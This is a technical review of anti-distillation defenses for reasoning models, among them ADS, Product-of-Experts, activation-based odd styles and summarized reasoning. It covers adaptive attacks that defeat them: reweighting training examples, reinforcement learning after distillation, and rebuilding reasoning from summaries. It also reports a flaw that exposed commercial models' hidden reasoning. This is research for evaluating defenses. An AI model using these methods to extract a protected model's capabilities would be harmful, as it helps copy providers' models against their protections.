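The same strength setting, $\lambda$, gives different teacher accuracy in different papers. At $\lambda = 0.08$, the teacher scored 38.6% on GSM8K for Hartman and colleagues but more than 70% for Libon and colleagues, although both groups used the same teacher. Savani and colleagues print a GSM8K trace from a teacher with 70.8% accuracy at $\lambda = 0.00357$, about a thirtieth of the value that gave Libon and colleagues similar accuracy. Libon and colleagues attribute their mismatch with the original paper to fitting a line through different data points, but this can hardly explain a factor of 30. The implementations may scale the gradient differently. Until researchers settle this, it is safer to compare results at equal teacher accuracy than at equal $\lambda$.

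## What happens when the student gives more weight to useful examples?

Unlike deleting junk from ADS traces, reweighting doesn't require the attacker to know what junk looks like. The attacker keeps every reply unchanged, estimates how much the student would gain from learning each one, and gives the useful replies more weight in training. Allouah and colleagues derive this strategy from a game between a provider and an attacker. When they tried it on GSM8K, most of the protection that ADS had shown against a naive student disappeared.

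### The rules of the game

For a prompt $x$, a language model gives each possible reply $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The game involves three such distributions. The undefended teacher is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the teacher the provider releases is $\pi_{\text{rel}}$. The student learns from $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, the mix of replies after the attacker reweights them.

Limits on both sides use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution $p$ departs from another, $q$:

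$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $p$ puts more weight on replies that are rare under $q$. The provider must keep the average divergence of $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ within a budget $\varepsilon$, so that customers still get something close to the normal teacher. The student must keep that of $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ from $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ within the adaptation budget $\rho$. The divergence is infinite if $p$ includes a reply that has zero probability under $q$, so the student can change the proportions of the released replies but can't add new ones.

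If $v(x, y)$ is the value of a reply to the student, the game is

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\; \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[v(x, y)\right]$$

where the average is over prompts $x$ and over replies $y$ drawn from $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, and each side stays within its budget. The provider moves first, knowing that the student will then choose the most valuable mix it can afford, and tries to make that mix worth as little as possible.

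### What is an example worth?

An example is valuable if training on it makes the student better at the task. To estimate this, Allouah and colleagues use the student's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a set of held-out problems:

$$v(x, y) = -\left\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{stu}}(y \mid x; \theta) \right\rangle$$

Here $\pi_{\text{stu}}$ is the student model and $\theta$ denotes its weights. Training on a reply moves the weights in the direction that makes the reply more likely. The value is positive if a small step in that direction also lowers the held-out loss, and negative if the step raises it. ADS estimates the harm of each token with the same inner product but the opposite sign, so the attacker is looking for what the provider tried to remove.

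The estimate is reliable only for small steps. It also scores each reply separately, so two nearly identical solutions can both score high even though the student would gain little from the second.

### Both best responses

The best strategies follow from a short calculation. Take a single prompt, and suppose that the student pays a price of $1/\eta$ for each unit of divergence instead of facing a hard limit. It then maximizes

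$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{eff}}(y)\,v(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_y \pi_{\text{eff}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{eff}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{rel}}(y)}$$

At the best mix, moving a sliver of probability from one reply to another cannot improve the total. The net benefit of a little more probability must therefore be the same for every reply:

$$v(y) - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{eff}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{rel}}(y)} = \text{constant}$$

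Solving for $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ gives

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}^{\star}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\eta\, v(x,y)}$$

The sharpness $\eta$ controls how much extra weight the student gives to valuable replies. A larger budget $\rho$ allows a larger $\eta$, and $\eta = 0$ gives the naive student.

The provider's calculation is the same except that it wants the value to be low:

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{\star}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{-\lambda\, v(x,y)}$$

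Applied one token at a time, with the value estimated from a proxy student, this is the principle behind ADS. But the formula minimizes the average value of the replies as released, so it is the best response to a student who doesn't reweight them. Allouah and colleagues also solve the full game, in which the provider expects reweighting. When both budgets are fully used, the provider's best choice for a single prompt becomes

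$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{\star}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; \exp\left(-\lambda\, e^{\eta\, v(y)}\right)$$

This cuts the most valuable replies far more severely and hardly distinguishes among the worthless ones. A reweighting student will concentrate on the good replies that remain, so the provider has to worry more about the best replies than the average one. The experiments use only the simpler defenses, and it is unknown how well the solution to the full game would work.

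### A cheaper defense from the same formula

The provider can replace the gradient-based value with something easier to compute. Allouah and colleagues propose the gap between the teacher's and a proxy student's log probabilities, which is the log of their ratio. Again for a single prompt,

$$v(y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{stu}}(y)}$$

A large gap marks a reply that the teacher finds natural and the proxy does not, which suggests that a student could learn something from it. Putting this value into the provider's simpler formula, and writing $\gamma$ for the strength, gives

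$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{\star}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\gamma}\; \pi_{\text{stu}}(y)^{\gamma}$$

This defense is called Product-of-Experts (PoE) because it multiplies the probabilities of two models. In practice, it combines their predictions for each next token. It needs one pass through the proxy per token, while ADS needs two.

PoE pulls the teacher toward the mistakes and habits of a weaker model and away from gibberish, whereas ADS can make gibberish more likely. In the earlier example, the undefended teacher picked "96" over an irrelevant word 97.5% of the time, and ADS picked it 66% of the time. Suppose the proxy gives the irrelevant word a probability of only 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.65$ and the same temperature of 0.6, PoE picks "96" 99.8% of the time, because both models give the irrelevant word a low probability. If "20", the result of adding 12 and 8 instead of multiplying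 them, replaces the irrelevant word and the proxy gives "20" and "96" equal probability, PoE picks "96" only 78% of the time.

### One training step with three examples

Suppose the student has only two weights, its held-out loss falls fastest in the direction $(2, 1)$, and a batch contains three traces. Each trace's value is the inner product of $(2, 1)$ with the direction that makes the trace more likely. The sharpness is 0.5, as in the experiments.

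| Trace | Direction that makes it more likely | Value $v$ | $e^{0.5v}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct solution | $(1, 0)$ | 2 | 2.72 | 70.5% |
| Correct but unhelpful solution | $(1, -2)$ | 0 | 1.00 | 26.0% |
| Garbled reply | $(-1, -2)$ | −4 | 0.14 | 3.5% |

The student computes the weights by dividing each number in the fourth column by the column's sum, 3.85. It then takes an ordinary training step, except that each trace's loss counts in proportion to its weight.

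A naive student gives each of the three traces a third of the weight. The average value of its batch is $(2 + 0 - 4)/3 \approx -0.67$, so a small step on this batch makes the student worse at the held-out problems. With the new weights, the average is about 1.27, so the step makes the student better at them. The student now learns almost nothing from the garbled reply, which caused most of the harm, and nobody had to define "garbled" to achieve this.

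The student recomputes the values at every step, since a solution useful early in training may teach it nothing later. A higher sharpness isn't always better. At $\eta = 2$, the clear solution would get 98% of the weight, so the student would in effect train on only one of the three examples.

The real traces that Allouah and colleagues print look much like those in the table. One with a positive value contains a calculation, rechecked several times, that a man who drives 37,000 miles every four months covers 999,000 miles in nine years. One with a negative value consists of the start of a problem about a spaceship, followed by a single word repeated for dozens of lines.

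In theory, the formula for $\pi_{\text{eff}}^{\star}$ changes the proportions of different replies to the same prompt, so it would leave the data unchanged if the attacker had only one reply per prompt. The implemented algorithm instead compares the traces in a batch, which answer different prompts, and can shift weight from one problem to another. A real attacker could do this too, so the experiment is still a fair attack. But the weights in each batch always add up to one, which means a batch of only garbled replies would count as much as a batch of clean ones. Allouah and colleagues used batches of six per device, so this should be rare unless most of the replies are bad.

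### The results

For each teacher, Allouah and colleagues trained a naive student and a reweighting student, keeping the rest of the training the same. The training sets had 5,238 GSM8K problems and 5,000 MATH problems. They ran each experiment with three random seeds, and the table shows averages with standard errors. They chose the strengths of ADS and PoE so that the two defended teachers were about equally accurate.

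| Problems | Defense | Teacher (%) | Naive student (%) | Reweighting student (%) | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2 | 57.2 ± 0.3 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 1× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82.1 | 34.3 ± 0.2 | 51.5 ± 1.5 | 2.93× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 81.6 | 39.3 ± 3.3 | 49.5 ± 1.2 | 1.64× |
| MATH | None | 61.8 | 15.2 ± 0.3 | 15.3 ± 0.4 | 1× |
| MATH | ADS | 61.2 | 9.0 ± 1.3 | 13.5 ± 1.0 | 3.85× |
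| MATH | PoE | 60.1 | 9.0 ± 2.9 | 12.9 ± 1.1 | 2.33× |

On GSM8K, reweighting raised the score of the student trained on ADS traces by 17 points, more than ten times the standard error of the difference. The protection ADS provides fell from 23 points to about 5, and the protection PoE provides fell from 18 to about 7. Each defense also lowers the teacher's accuracy by 5 or 6 points, so when the student reweights, customers lose about as much accuracy as the attacker does.

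Reweighting hardly changed the undefended scores, which fell by half a point on GSM8K and rose by a tenth of a point on MATH. It therefore helps when a defense has made some replies much worse than others, rather than improving this student's training in general. Testing it only on ordinary data would have made it look useless.

As a share of the available gain, the gains on MATH are about the same as on GSM8K, though they are smaller in points because the student is weak at MATH. With ADS traces, the naive student kept 59% of the available gain on GSM8K and the reweighting student kept 90%. On MATH the shares were 56% and 88%. The MATH results are noisier, however, and the 3.9-point improvement on PoE traces has a standard error of about 3.1, so it could be chance. The same student also reached 11.25% on MATH after training on only questions and answers, which is higher than either naive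 student scored with defended traces. An attacker with an answer key could have beaten those naive scores without any reasoning from the teacher, so much of the recovery on MATH only brings the student back to the score it could have reached from the answers alone.

### What a filter for wrong answers misses

Filtering is a crude form of reweighting in which every trace gets either full weight or none. Its effect depends on how the attacker chooses which traces to keep. A filter that removes wrong answers keeps any harmful ADS trace that ends with the right answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for cases where the teacher still gets the answer right under ADS, but its reasoning contains meaningless tokens or switches to another language partway through an English problem. The held-out loss can expose such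 a trace, because learning to write that way makes the student worse at solving problems.

Reweighting weights each trace as a whole, so when a sound solution is followed by dozens of lines of repetition, the student can only learn from both or neither. Deleting the repetition would let it learn from the solution alone. Combining reweighting with deletion should therefore work better than either method alone, but there seems to be no published test of the combination.

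Neither would help much if the defense left no good replies to favor. Rewriting every trace, as Ma and colleagues do, might achieve this. Allouah and colleagues note that the papers on trace rewriting did not test a reweighting student. Their own experiments cover only ADS and PoE, so whether rewriting would defeat such a student is still an open question.

### The ranking of the defenses changes

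On GSM8K, ADS leaks less than PoE to the naive student (34% against 39%) but more to the reweighting student (51.5% against 49.5%). This is likely because ADS produces a mixture of clean and ruined traces, so the student can gain a lot by favoring the clean ones. PoE reduces the traces' usefulness more evenly.

Both leads are small relative to their standard errors. ADS leads by 4.9 points in the naive test, with a standard error of about 3.3, and PoE leads by 2.0 points in the adaptive test, with a standard error of about 1.9. Allouah and colleagues conclude that neither defense is better in every case. A safer conclusion is that the adaptive test removes the main reason for preferring ADS, which nearly triples the time to generate a reply on GSM8K, while PoE adds 64%.

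PoE's traces are also easier to follow. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step, and more PoE traces than ADS traces got high grades on both sets of problems. A human graded 30 of the traces without knowing which teacher produced them, and those grades differed from Claude's by 0.4 points on average. PoE traces are often shorter than the undefended teacher's, with less backtracking, and sometimes take a different route. For a problem that gives $f(xy) = f(x)/y$ and $f(30) = 20$ and asks for $f(40)$, the undefended teacher first worked out a general formula for $f$. With PoE, the teacher substituted $x = 30$ and $y = 4/3$ and got the answer directly.

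Comparisons with ADS remain common in newer work. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters*, from October 2026, aims to improve on ADS, but defines the attacker as someone who trains a student on the collected traces in the standard way. Any lead over ADS in such a test could shrink or reverse if the student gave more weight to useful examples, as ADS's lead over PoE did.

### Held-out problems and gradients

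The reweighting student measures how useful each example is against a held-out set, for which Allouah and colleagues set aside 2,246 problems from GSM8K and 2,500 from MATH. They do not say who wrote the solutions used to compute the loss, which affects how realistic the attack is. If the undefended teacher wrote them, a real attacker could not have got them. If they are the human-written solutions that come with the datasets, the attacker already has more than 2,000 good worked examples and could add them to the training data. A student trained directly on the held-out solutions would be a useful comparison.

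There is some evidence that the held-out set alone does not explain the recovery. It affects training only through the weight of each trace, so the student is never trained to imitate a held-out solution. The same procedure also gave no improvement on undefended traces.

ADS is also built around a held-out loss, which Savani and colleagues computed on 30% of the training prompts, the same share as the 2,246 GSM8K problems in the newer study. If the provider and the attacker used the same problems, the student would be judging traces by almost the same measure that the provider had used to degrade them. A real attacker would have to guess what the provider was protecting. The attack may be weaker with a smaller held-out set, or one from a slightly different subject. It would be even harder to set up for creative writing, where a low loss on someone else's text is a poor sign of quality.

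The method also requires gradients, which the attacker can compute only with access to the student's weights. An attacker who has downloaded Llama-3.2-3B has that access, but the method won't work through a hosted training service that only accepts a file of examples. At each step, the attacker has to compute a gradient on held-out problems and score every trace in the batch, on top of the usual training. Libon and colleagues would not count this extra computation. The timings in the table cover only the teacher's side, so they don't measure how much reweighting slows the student's training.

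### Another lower bound

The reweighting student's score is again only a lower bound on leakage, because other strategies might do better. Allouah and colleagues themselves name richer adaptive attacks as a natural extension of their work. Write $a_0$ for the naive strategy and $a_1$ for the reweighting they tested, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be all the ways of reweighting the released replies and $\mathcal{A}$ everything that an attacker could do. For ADS on GSM8K,

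$$\underbrace{L(a_0, d)}_{34.3\%} \;<\; \underbrace{L(a_1, d)}_{51.5\%} \;\leq\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{R}} L(a, d) \;\leq\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L(a, d)$$

The last two quantities are unknown. The experiments within $\mathcal{R}$ used one sharpness setting and one rough estimate of value, and another choice might have done better. Methods outside $\mathcal{R}$ include cleaning the text, asking the teacher again, and reinforcement learning after distillation, in which the student learns from its own attempts.

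A provider who tolerates up to 53% leakage therefore can't rely on the adaptive result of 51.5%, because a slightly better attack could exceed the limit. The ranking of ADS and PoE is equally provisional. An attack that cleans the traces before reweighting them would probably gain more against ADS, which leaves more to clean, but the present numbers don't establish that.

The game does supply a ceiling of a kind. However the student reweights the replies within its budget $\rho$, the average value it extracts satisfies

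$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}[v] \;\leq\; \frac{\rho + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\left[e^{\eta v}\right]}{\eta} \qquad \text{for every } \eta > 0$$

In the three-example batch, the new weights have a divergence of about 0.385 from equal weights. With that as the budget and $\eta = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 1.27. The student obtained exactly this value, so no other weighting with the same budget could have done better. But this limit applies to estimated value in a single step, and a provider needs a limit on the student's accuracy after hundreds of steps. It also does not cover an attacker who edits the replies or finds other data, because the rules of the game exclude both.

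## Do the results last if the attacker keeps training?

The attackers described so far stop once the student has trained on the teacher's replies. A company trying to build a competitive model would probably go on to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practices on problems and learns from its own attempts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, which Javaheri and colleagues released in September 2026, argues that tests of a defense should include this step. Their experiments suggest that RL can undo the damage ADS does and can make summaries of reasoning almost as useful as the full text. Both findings depend heavily on the choice of student.

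### Learning from right and wrong attempts

RL on checkable problems requires questions and a way to check answers, but no teacher. The model attempts each question several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whereas STaR learns only from the right ones.

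Javaheri and colleagues used a common version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If the rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, attempt $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

and training raises the probability of attempts with positive scores and lowers that of the rest. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question.

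Distillation can help RL with problems the student rarely solves. Suppose a student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 0.8%, so RL will almost never have a correct attempt to reinforce. If distillation raises the success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 34%, which gives RL correct attempts to reinforce even though the student still fails the problem 95% of the time.

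### Problems a student solves sometimes

Accuracy hardly registers such a change. A better measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right, averaged over problems. With $N$ problems, and a probability $p_j$ that a single attempt at problem $j$ succeeds,

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_j)^k\right]$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Here is an invented example with four problems, showing how often a student solves each one.

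| Training | A | B | C | D | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| RL only | 95% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| Distillation only | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 94% |
| Distillation on defended traces | 40% | 20% | 6% | 3% | 17% | 87% |
| Distillation, then RL | 95% | 85% | 70% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

RL alone makes the student reliable on A and B but cannot help with C and D, because the student never solves them. Distillation gives lower accuracy than RL, but the distilled student solves every problem occasionally, and RL can then make those successes frequent. The student trained on defended traces scores 17%, which is below its starting score, so the defense would appear to work if testing stopped here. But its pass@32 is nearly as high as that of the student trained on undefended traces, so RL has almost as many occasional successes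 to reinforce.

Javaheri and colleagues found the same contrast between RL and distillation in real models. They sampled 256 answers per question and calculated pass@k for $k$ up to 128. RL raised accuracy more than distillation, but distillation raised pass@k more at high $k$. They did not report pass@k for students trained on ADS traces, so the defended row in the example is only a possible explanation of what happens to those students. Pass@k at high $k$ also counts lucky guesses, which are easy to make when the answer is a small whole number.

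The two kinds of training penalize different failings. Apart from sampling noise, imitating a teacher's replies minimizes the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$, where $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution and $p_S$ is the student's. This divergence becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to a solution that the teacher sometimes uses, so the student has to give some probability to all the teacher's methods, including some that it can't yet carry out reliably.

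RL with a small bonus for variety, of weight $\beta$, minimizes a divergence in the opposite direction. Let $p^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be an imaginary teacher who strongly prefers right answers. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p^*) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_S}[r] - H(p_S) + \text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the student's replies are. The average reward is over the student's own attempts, so the student pays little for ignoring a correct method as long as another one works. Javaheri and colleagues offer this as a speculative explanation of the pass@k results.

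### Why an attacker would use both

The next table shows average scores on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math, another set of competition problems. Each student used the same questions for distillation and for RL.

| Student | RL only (%) | Distillation only (%) | Distillation, then RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.3 | 35.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.6 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
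| Gemma 2B | 14.7 | 13.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.3 | 19.8 | 30.5 |

The combination did best for every student, so an attacker with enough computing power for RL has a reason to use it. Published training methods also combine the two. DeepSeek's developers, for example, described three cycles of training on collected reasoning followed by RL. RL takes a lot of computing power, and Javaheri and colleagues didn't have enough to use it on students with more than 3 billion parameters.

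The difference between the last column and the first is how much the teacher's replies help an attacker who can use RL. The replies add more than 6 points for Gemma and Llama. They add only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the three Qwen students, so a defense has very little to protect there.

### ADS before and after reinforcement learning

In their main test of ADS, Javaheri and colleagues used the smallest Qwen student and set the defense to three strengths, which reduced the teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal value. They think even the 10% loss is probably more than a provider would accept. In an appendix, they repeat the test at the two weaker settings with a Llama-3.2-3B student, a larger teacher and harder training questions. The table shows average scores on the same three sets of problems.

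| Traces used for distillation | Teacher's loss | Qwen before RL (%) | Qwen after RL (%) | Llama before RL (%) | Llama after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended | 0% | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| ADS, low | 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| ADS, mild | 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| ADS, high | 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

Before RL, low ADS lowered the Qwen student's score by 3 points and mild ADS lowered it by 7. After RL, both defended students scored slightly higher than the undefended one. These later differences are too small to mean anything, since a score near 36% on MATH-500 alone has a standard error of about two points.

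It makes sense that RL can repair this kind of damage, because attempts in which the student inserts junk words or wanders off the subject are more likely to end in a wrong answer, so RL makes them rarer. RL doesn't remove a bad habit that usually leads to the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for instance, tends to write a program and then make up its output. The made-up output is often correct, so RL reinforced the habit, while distillation replaced it and gave a better score (84.7% against 79.3%).

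But the Qwen student is a poor test of whether RL defeats ADS. It reached 40.3% with RL alone and 40.6% when it also trained on undefended traces. The teacher added only 0.3 points, so the defense had almost no gain to block, as with Jiang's math student. The student trained on ADS traces ended up at 40.8%. It may have learned from them, or RL may have made them irrelevant. Javaheri and colleagues report elsewhere that Qwen2.5 students finished RL at the same level whether or not distillation came first. They suggest this is because RL can improve these models even when the rewards are meaningless.

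The Minerva Math scores provide some better evidence. The Qwen student scored 36.9% with RL alone and 39.4% with undefended traces as well. The students trained on low and mild ADS traces scored 39.3% and 39.2%, so they kept almost all of the small gain from undefended traces.

For the Llama student, by contrast, ADS had a larger effect after RL. The gap between the student trained on undefended traces and the one trained on low-strength ADS traces grew from 1.4 points before RL to 5.6 points after it. On GSM8K alone, the final gap was 8.8 points, more than four times its standard error. Training on undefended traces added 3.6 points to this student's score after RL, and ADS removed all of that gain. A test that stopped after distillation would have understated the effect of ADS.

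The lower bound on leakage still holds, since the defended student's score rose from 17.1% to 22.3%. An attacker could discard the traces and reach 24.3% with RL alone, so ADS can lower the attacker's final score by at most 3.6 points, the amount that undefended traces would have added. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the lasting gap may only reflect a worse teacher. This explanation would matter little to a provider, who wants the student to learn less and has already given up a tenth of the teacher's accuracy to achieve that. Weaker settings reduced the teacher's accuracy less, but had no visible effect on the Llama student even before RL.

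### When the damage lasts

At the highest strength, the naive result still holds for an attacker who uses RL. The Qwen student was 25 points behind the undefended student after distillation and still 6 points behind after RL.

The damage lasted only on harder problems. On GSM8K, the student recovered to 45.3%, about the same as the undefended student's 45.6%. On Minerva Math it stayed 8 points behind, and on MATH-500 more than 10. After distillation, the student solved only about 8% of the problems in each harder set, so many of its groups of attempts during RL probably contained no success to learn from. A longer RL run might have closed more of the gap.

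The traces show why the student had so little to build on. In one example at high strength, two burgers and a soda cost $2.10, a burger and two sodas cost $2.40, and the teacher model has to find the price of a soda, which is 90 cents. It first says that a burger costs 150 cents and a soda 60, later arrives at 45, and then starts writing instructions to a math teacher. This trace contains no method for solving the problem, so cleaning would not make it usable and RL would have no method to recover from it.

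Customers get the same replies as the attacker. If the teacher normally solves 65 of 100 problems, an 86% loss leaves it solving about nine. The provider has protected the model by making it nearly useless, and the attacker can still skip distillation and reach 40.3% with RL alone.

### Summaries instead of full reasoning

Commercial providers more often hide their models' reasoning and show customers a summary. Javaheri and colleagues tested how well this protects against distillation, starting with an open teacher, Qwen2.5-14B after RL, so they could compare the summaries with the full traces. They trained one Llama-3.2-3B student on the full traces and another on approximate traces that a weaker model had rebuilt from the summaries.

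| Stage | Traces | GSM8K (%) | Minerva Math (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | None | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| After distillation | Full | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| After distillation | Rebuilt | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| After RL | Full | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| After RL | Rebuilt | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| After a second round of both | Full | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| After a second round of both | Rebuilt | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |

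After distillation, the student trained on rebuilt traces was behind the one trained on full traces on all three sets. After RL, it was level on the two harder sets and well above what RL achieved alone. But on GSM8K it was still 12 points behind, and would have done better with RL alone. Over all three sets, it kept about 39% of the gain from full traces.

Javaheri and colleagues base their conclusion on the harder sets, because attackers would want help with problems where the teacher is far ahead of the student. But this teacher was probably far ahead on GSM8K too, since a model half its size from the same family scored 88.9% there after RL. A stronger reason to discount the GSM8K result is that the shortfall disappeared after a second round of distillation and RL on harder questions. In that round, small gaps of 2.6 and 1.8 points opened on the other two sets. No comparison student had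 two rounds of RL alone, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from the teacher.

A student trained on solutions that the weaker model wrote without seeing the summaries did no better after RL than a student with no distillation, so the useful information was in the summaries. A student trained directly on the summaries improved at first but had lost the advantage by the end of RL, so a test that stops after distillation can also make a defense look less effective than it is.

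Javaheri and colleagues found a similar pattern with commercial teachers. They obtained full reasoning from GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a flaw they had reported to the companies. Students trained on this reasoning averaged 28.8% and 29.1%, respectively, after RL, compared with 24.3% for RL alone. Students trained on traces rebuilt from the two models' summaries reached similar levels, although the one that used GPT-5 mini was again somewhat worse on GSM8K. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov also transferred reasoning ability from commercial models that show only summaries.

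Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defense is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct approximate reasoning. But their evidence covers only math, and the successful experiments with summaries all used one small student. Qwen students showed no difference between full traces, rebuilt traces and no distillation, and the Gemma and Falcon models they tried were too weak for a useful test. The reasoning was also short, with a median of 175 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the main setting, so a summary can keep most of the steps.

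### Do the companies' own tests disagree?

Anthropic ran a comparison in which summaries looked much more protective. A student trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarized reasoning scored 71.8%, according to 许's report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic announces progress against distillation"). The benchmark has 500 real software problems and checks each fix by running tests. The gap is 43 problems, about three times its standard error. The figures accompanied Anthropic's October 2026 post *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, which also covers the company's account and access controls.

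The paper doesn't give the student's score before distillation, so the size of the protection is hard to judge. Summaries let the student keep 79% of the available gain if it started at 40%, but only 17% if it started at 70%.

The report also doesn't mention RL. If Anthropic measured the students right after distillation, Javaheri and colleagues would have predicted a gap, because their student trained on rebuilt traces was also behind at that point. We then wouldn't know whether the 8.6-point gap would last through further training.

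OpenAI's evidence challenges them more, because its students did go through RL. OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes a test from it that used coding and defensive security tasks. Students trained on exact traces outperformed students trained on high-level summaries, even after what O'Shei calls lightweight RL. A longer RL run might have narrowed the gap or, as happened with ADS and the Llama student, widened it.

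Even this result is consistent with the academic one if the students trained on unmodified summaries. Javaheri and colleagues also found that training on unmodified summaries gave no benefit after RL. Their students caught up only when trained on traces rebuilt from the summaries. Going by 许 and O’Shei's descriptions, neither company's comparison included such students.

The tasks also differ. In a short math problem, a summary can include each step and its result, and a weak model can fill in the arithmetic. Fixing a fault in a large program may involve reading many files and abandoning several wrong ideas. A summary may omit most of that, so the student may need to be more capable to fill the gaps. Anthropic's student was probably far larger than 3 billion parameters, since it solved four fifths of the problems on a hard coding test. A larger student might reconstruct missing reasoning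 better, or might have nothing left to learn from a summary.

To settle this, a researcher would have to train a large student on coding traces rebuilt from summaries, then run full RL on it, and compare it with students given the full traces and students trained with RL alone. Until then, the 8.6 points, measured from Anthropic's 80.4% baseline, are best read as an upper bound on the protection that summaries provide against the strongest attacker.

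## Have any defenses held up against adaptive tests?

Some defenses have held up against the adaptive attacks that their designers tried. Besides Product-of-Experts, four designs from 2026 came with at least one such test, and several of the attacks failed. But the designers tried few attacks, and most were mild. Only one design faced both a mild attack and a strong one, and it held up against the mild one but not the strong one.

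### Odd writing styles

*Antidistillation is Cheap* describes a defense that makes the teacher write in an odd style for flagged users. It works on the teacher's activations, the numbers that a model passes from layer to layer as it processes text. The researchers had their teacher, Gemma 3 12B, answer the same 200 problems normally and in the odd style. They averaged the activations over each reply and subtracted the normal average from the odd one, which gives a direction that stands for the style. When a flagged user asks a question, the provider adds this direction to the activation $x_t$ at each token:

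$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha\,\lVert x_t \rVert\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$, between 0.03 and 0.1, sets the size of the push relative to the activation. The push stops after 50 to 150 tokens because, without a limit, one of the styles produced rambling text that never solved the problem. The method needs no proxy student and barely slows the teacher.

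The four styles are terse notes, an irrelevant digression, a false start followed by a correction, and dense jargon. After naive training on a mix of these styles, three students' accuracy on GSM8K fell by between 9% and just over 11%, and the strongest student's fell by between 6% and 7%.

The researchers then tried two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker ran the traces through DIPPER, a model that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs. This did not restore the students' performance. In the second, the attacker had a much more capable model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, restate each trace in plain, consistent prose without irrelevant material. The attacker did not tell it which styles to expect. The cleaned traces were "easily distillable", and the three wordier styles became better training material than the terse notes, probably because more detail survived the cleaning. The researchers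 concede that an attacker with such a model can substantially undermine the defense.

Some of the recovery may come from the rewriting model rather than the teacher. The researchers told the rewriting model not to recompute anything, but they did not train a student on that model's own solutions for comparison.

They also tested whether a user could switch the style off by asking for plain English. The request worked when the provider had set the style with a prompt, but not when it had used activations. The evidence is thin, with only one printed reply for each case, and the two replies seem to answer different problems (one about babysitting pay, the other about buying a wallet).

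The defense also needs a good detector. When the provider altered half of the training replies or fewer, the students scored about as well as when it altered none. Their scores clearly dropped only when it altered 75%.

### Rewritten and shortened reasoning

Ma and colleagues use a second model, gpt-oss-120b, to rewrite each finished trace. They found the instruction for this model through a five-round automated search. A language model proposed candidates, and the researchers scored each one by how much it lowered the accuracy of three proxy students. The highest-scoring instruction was to use dense technical vocabulary.

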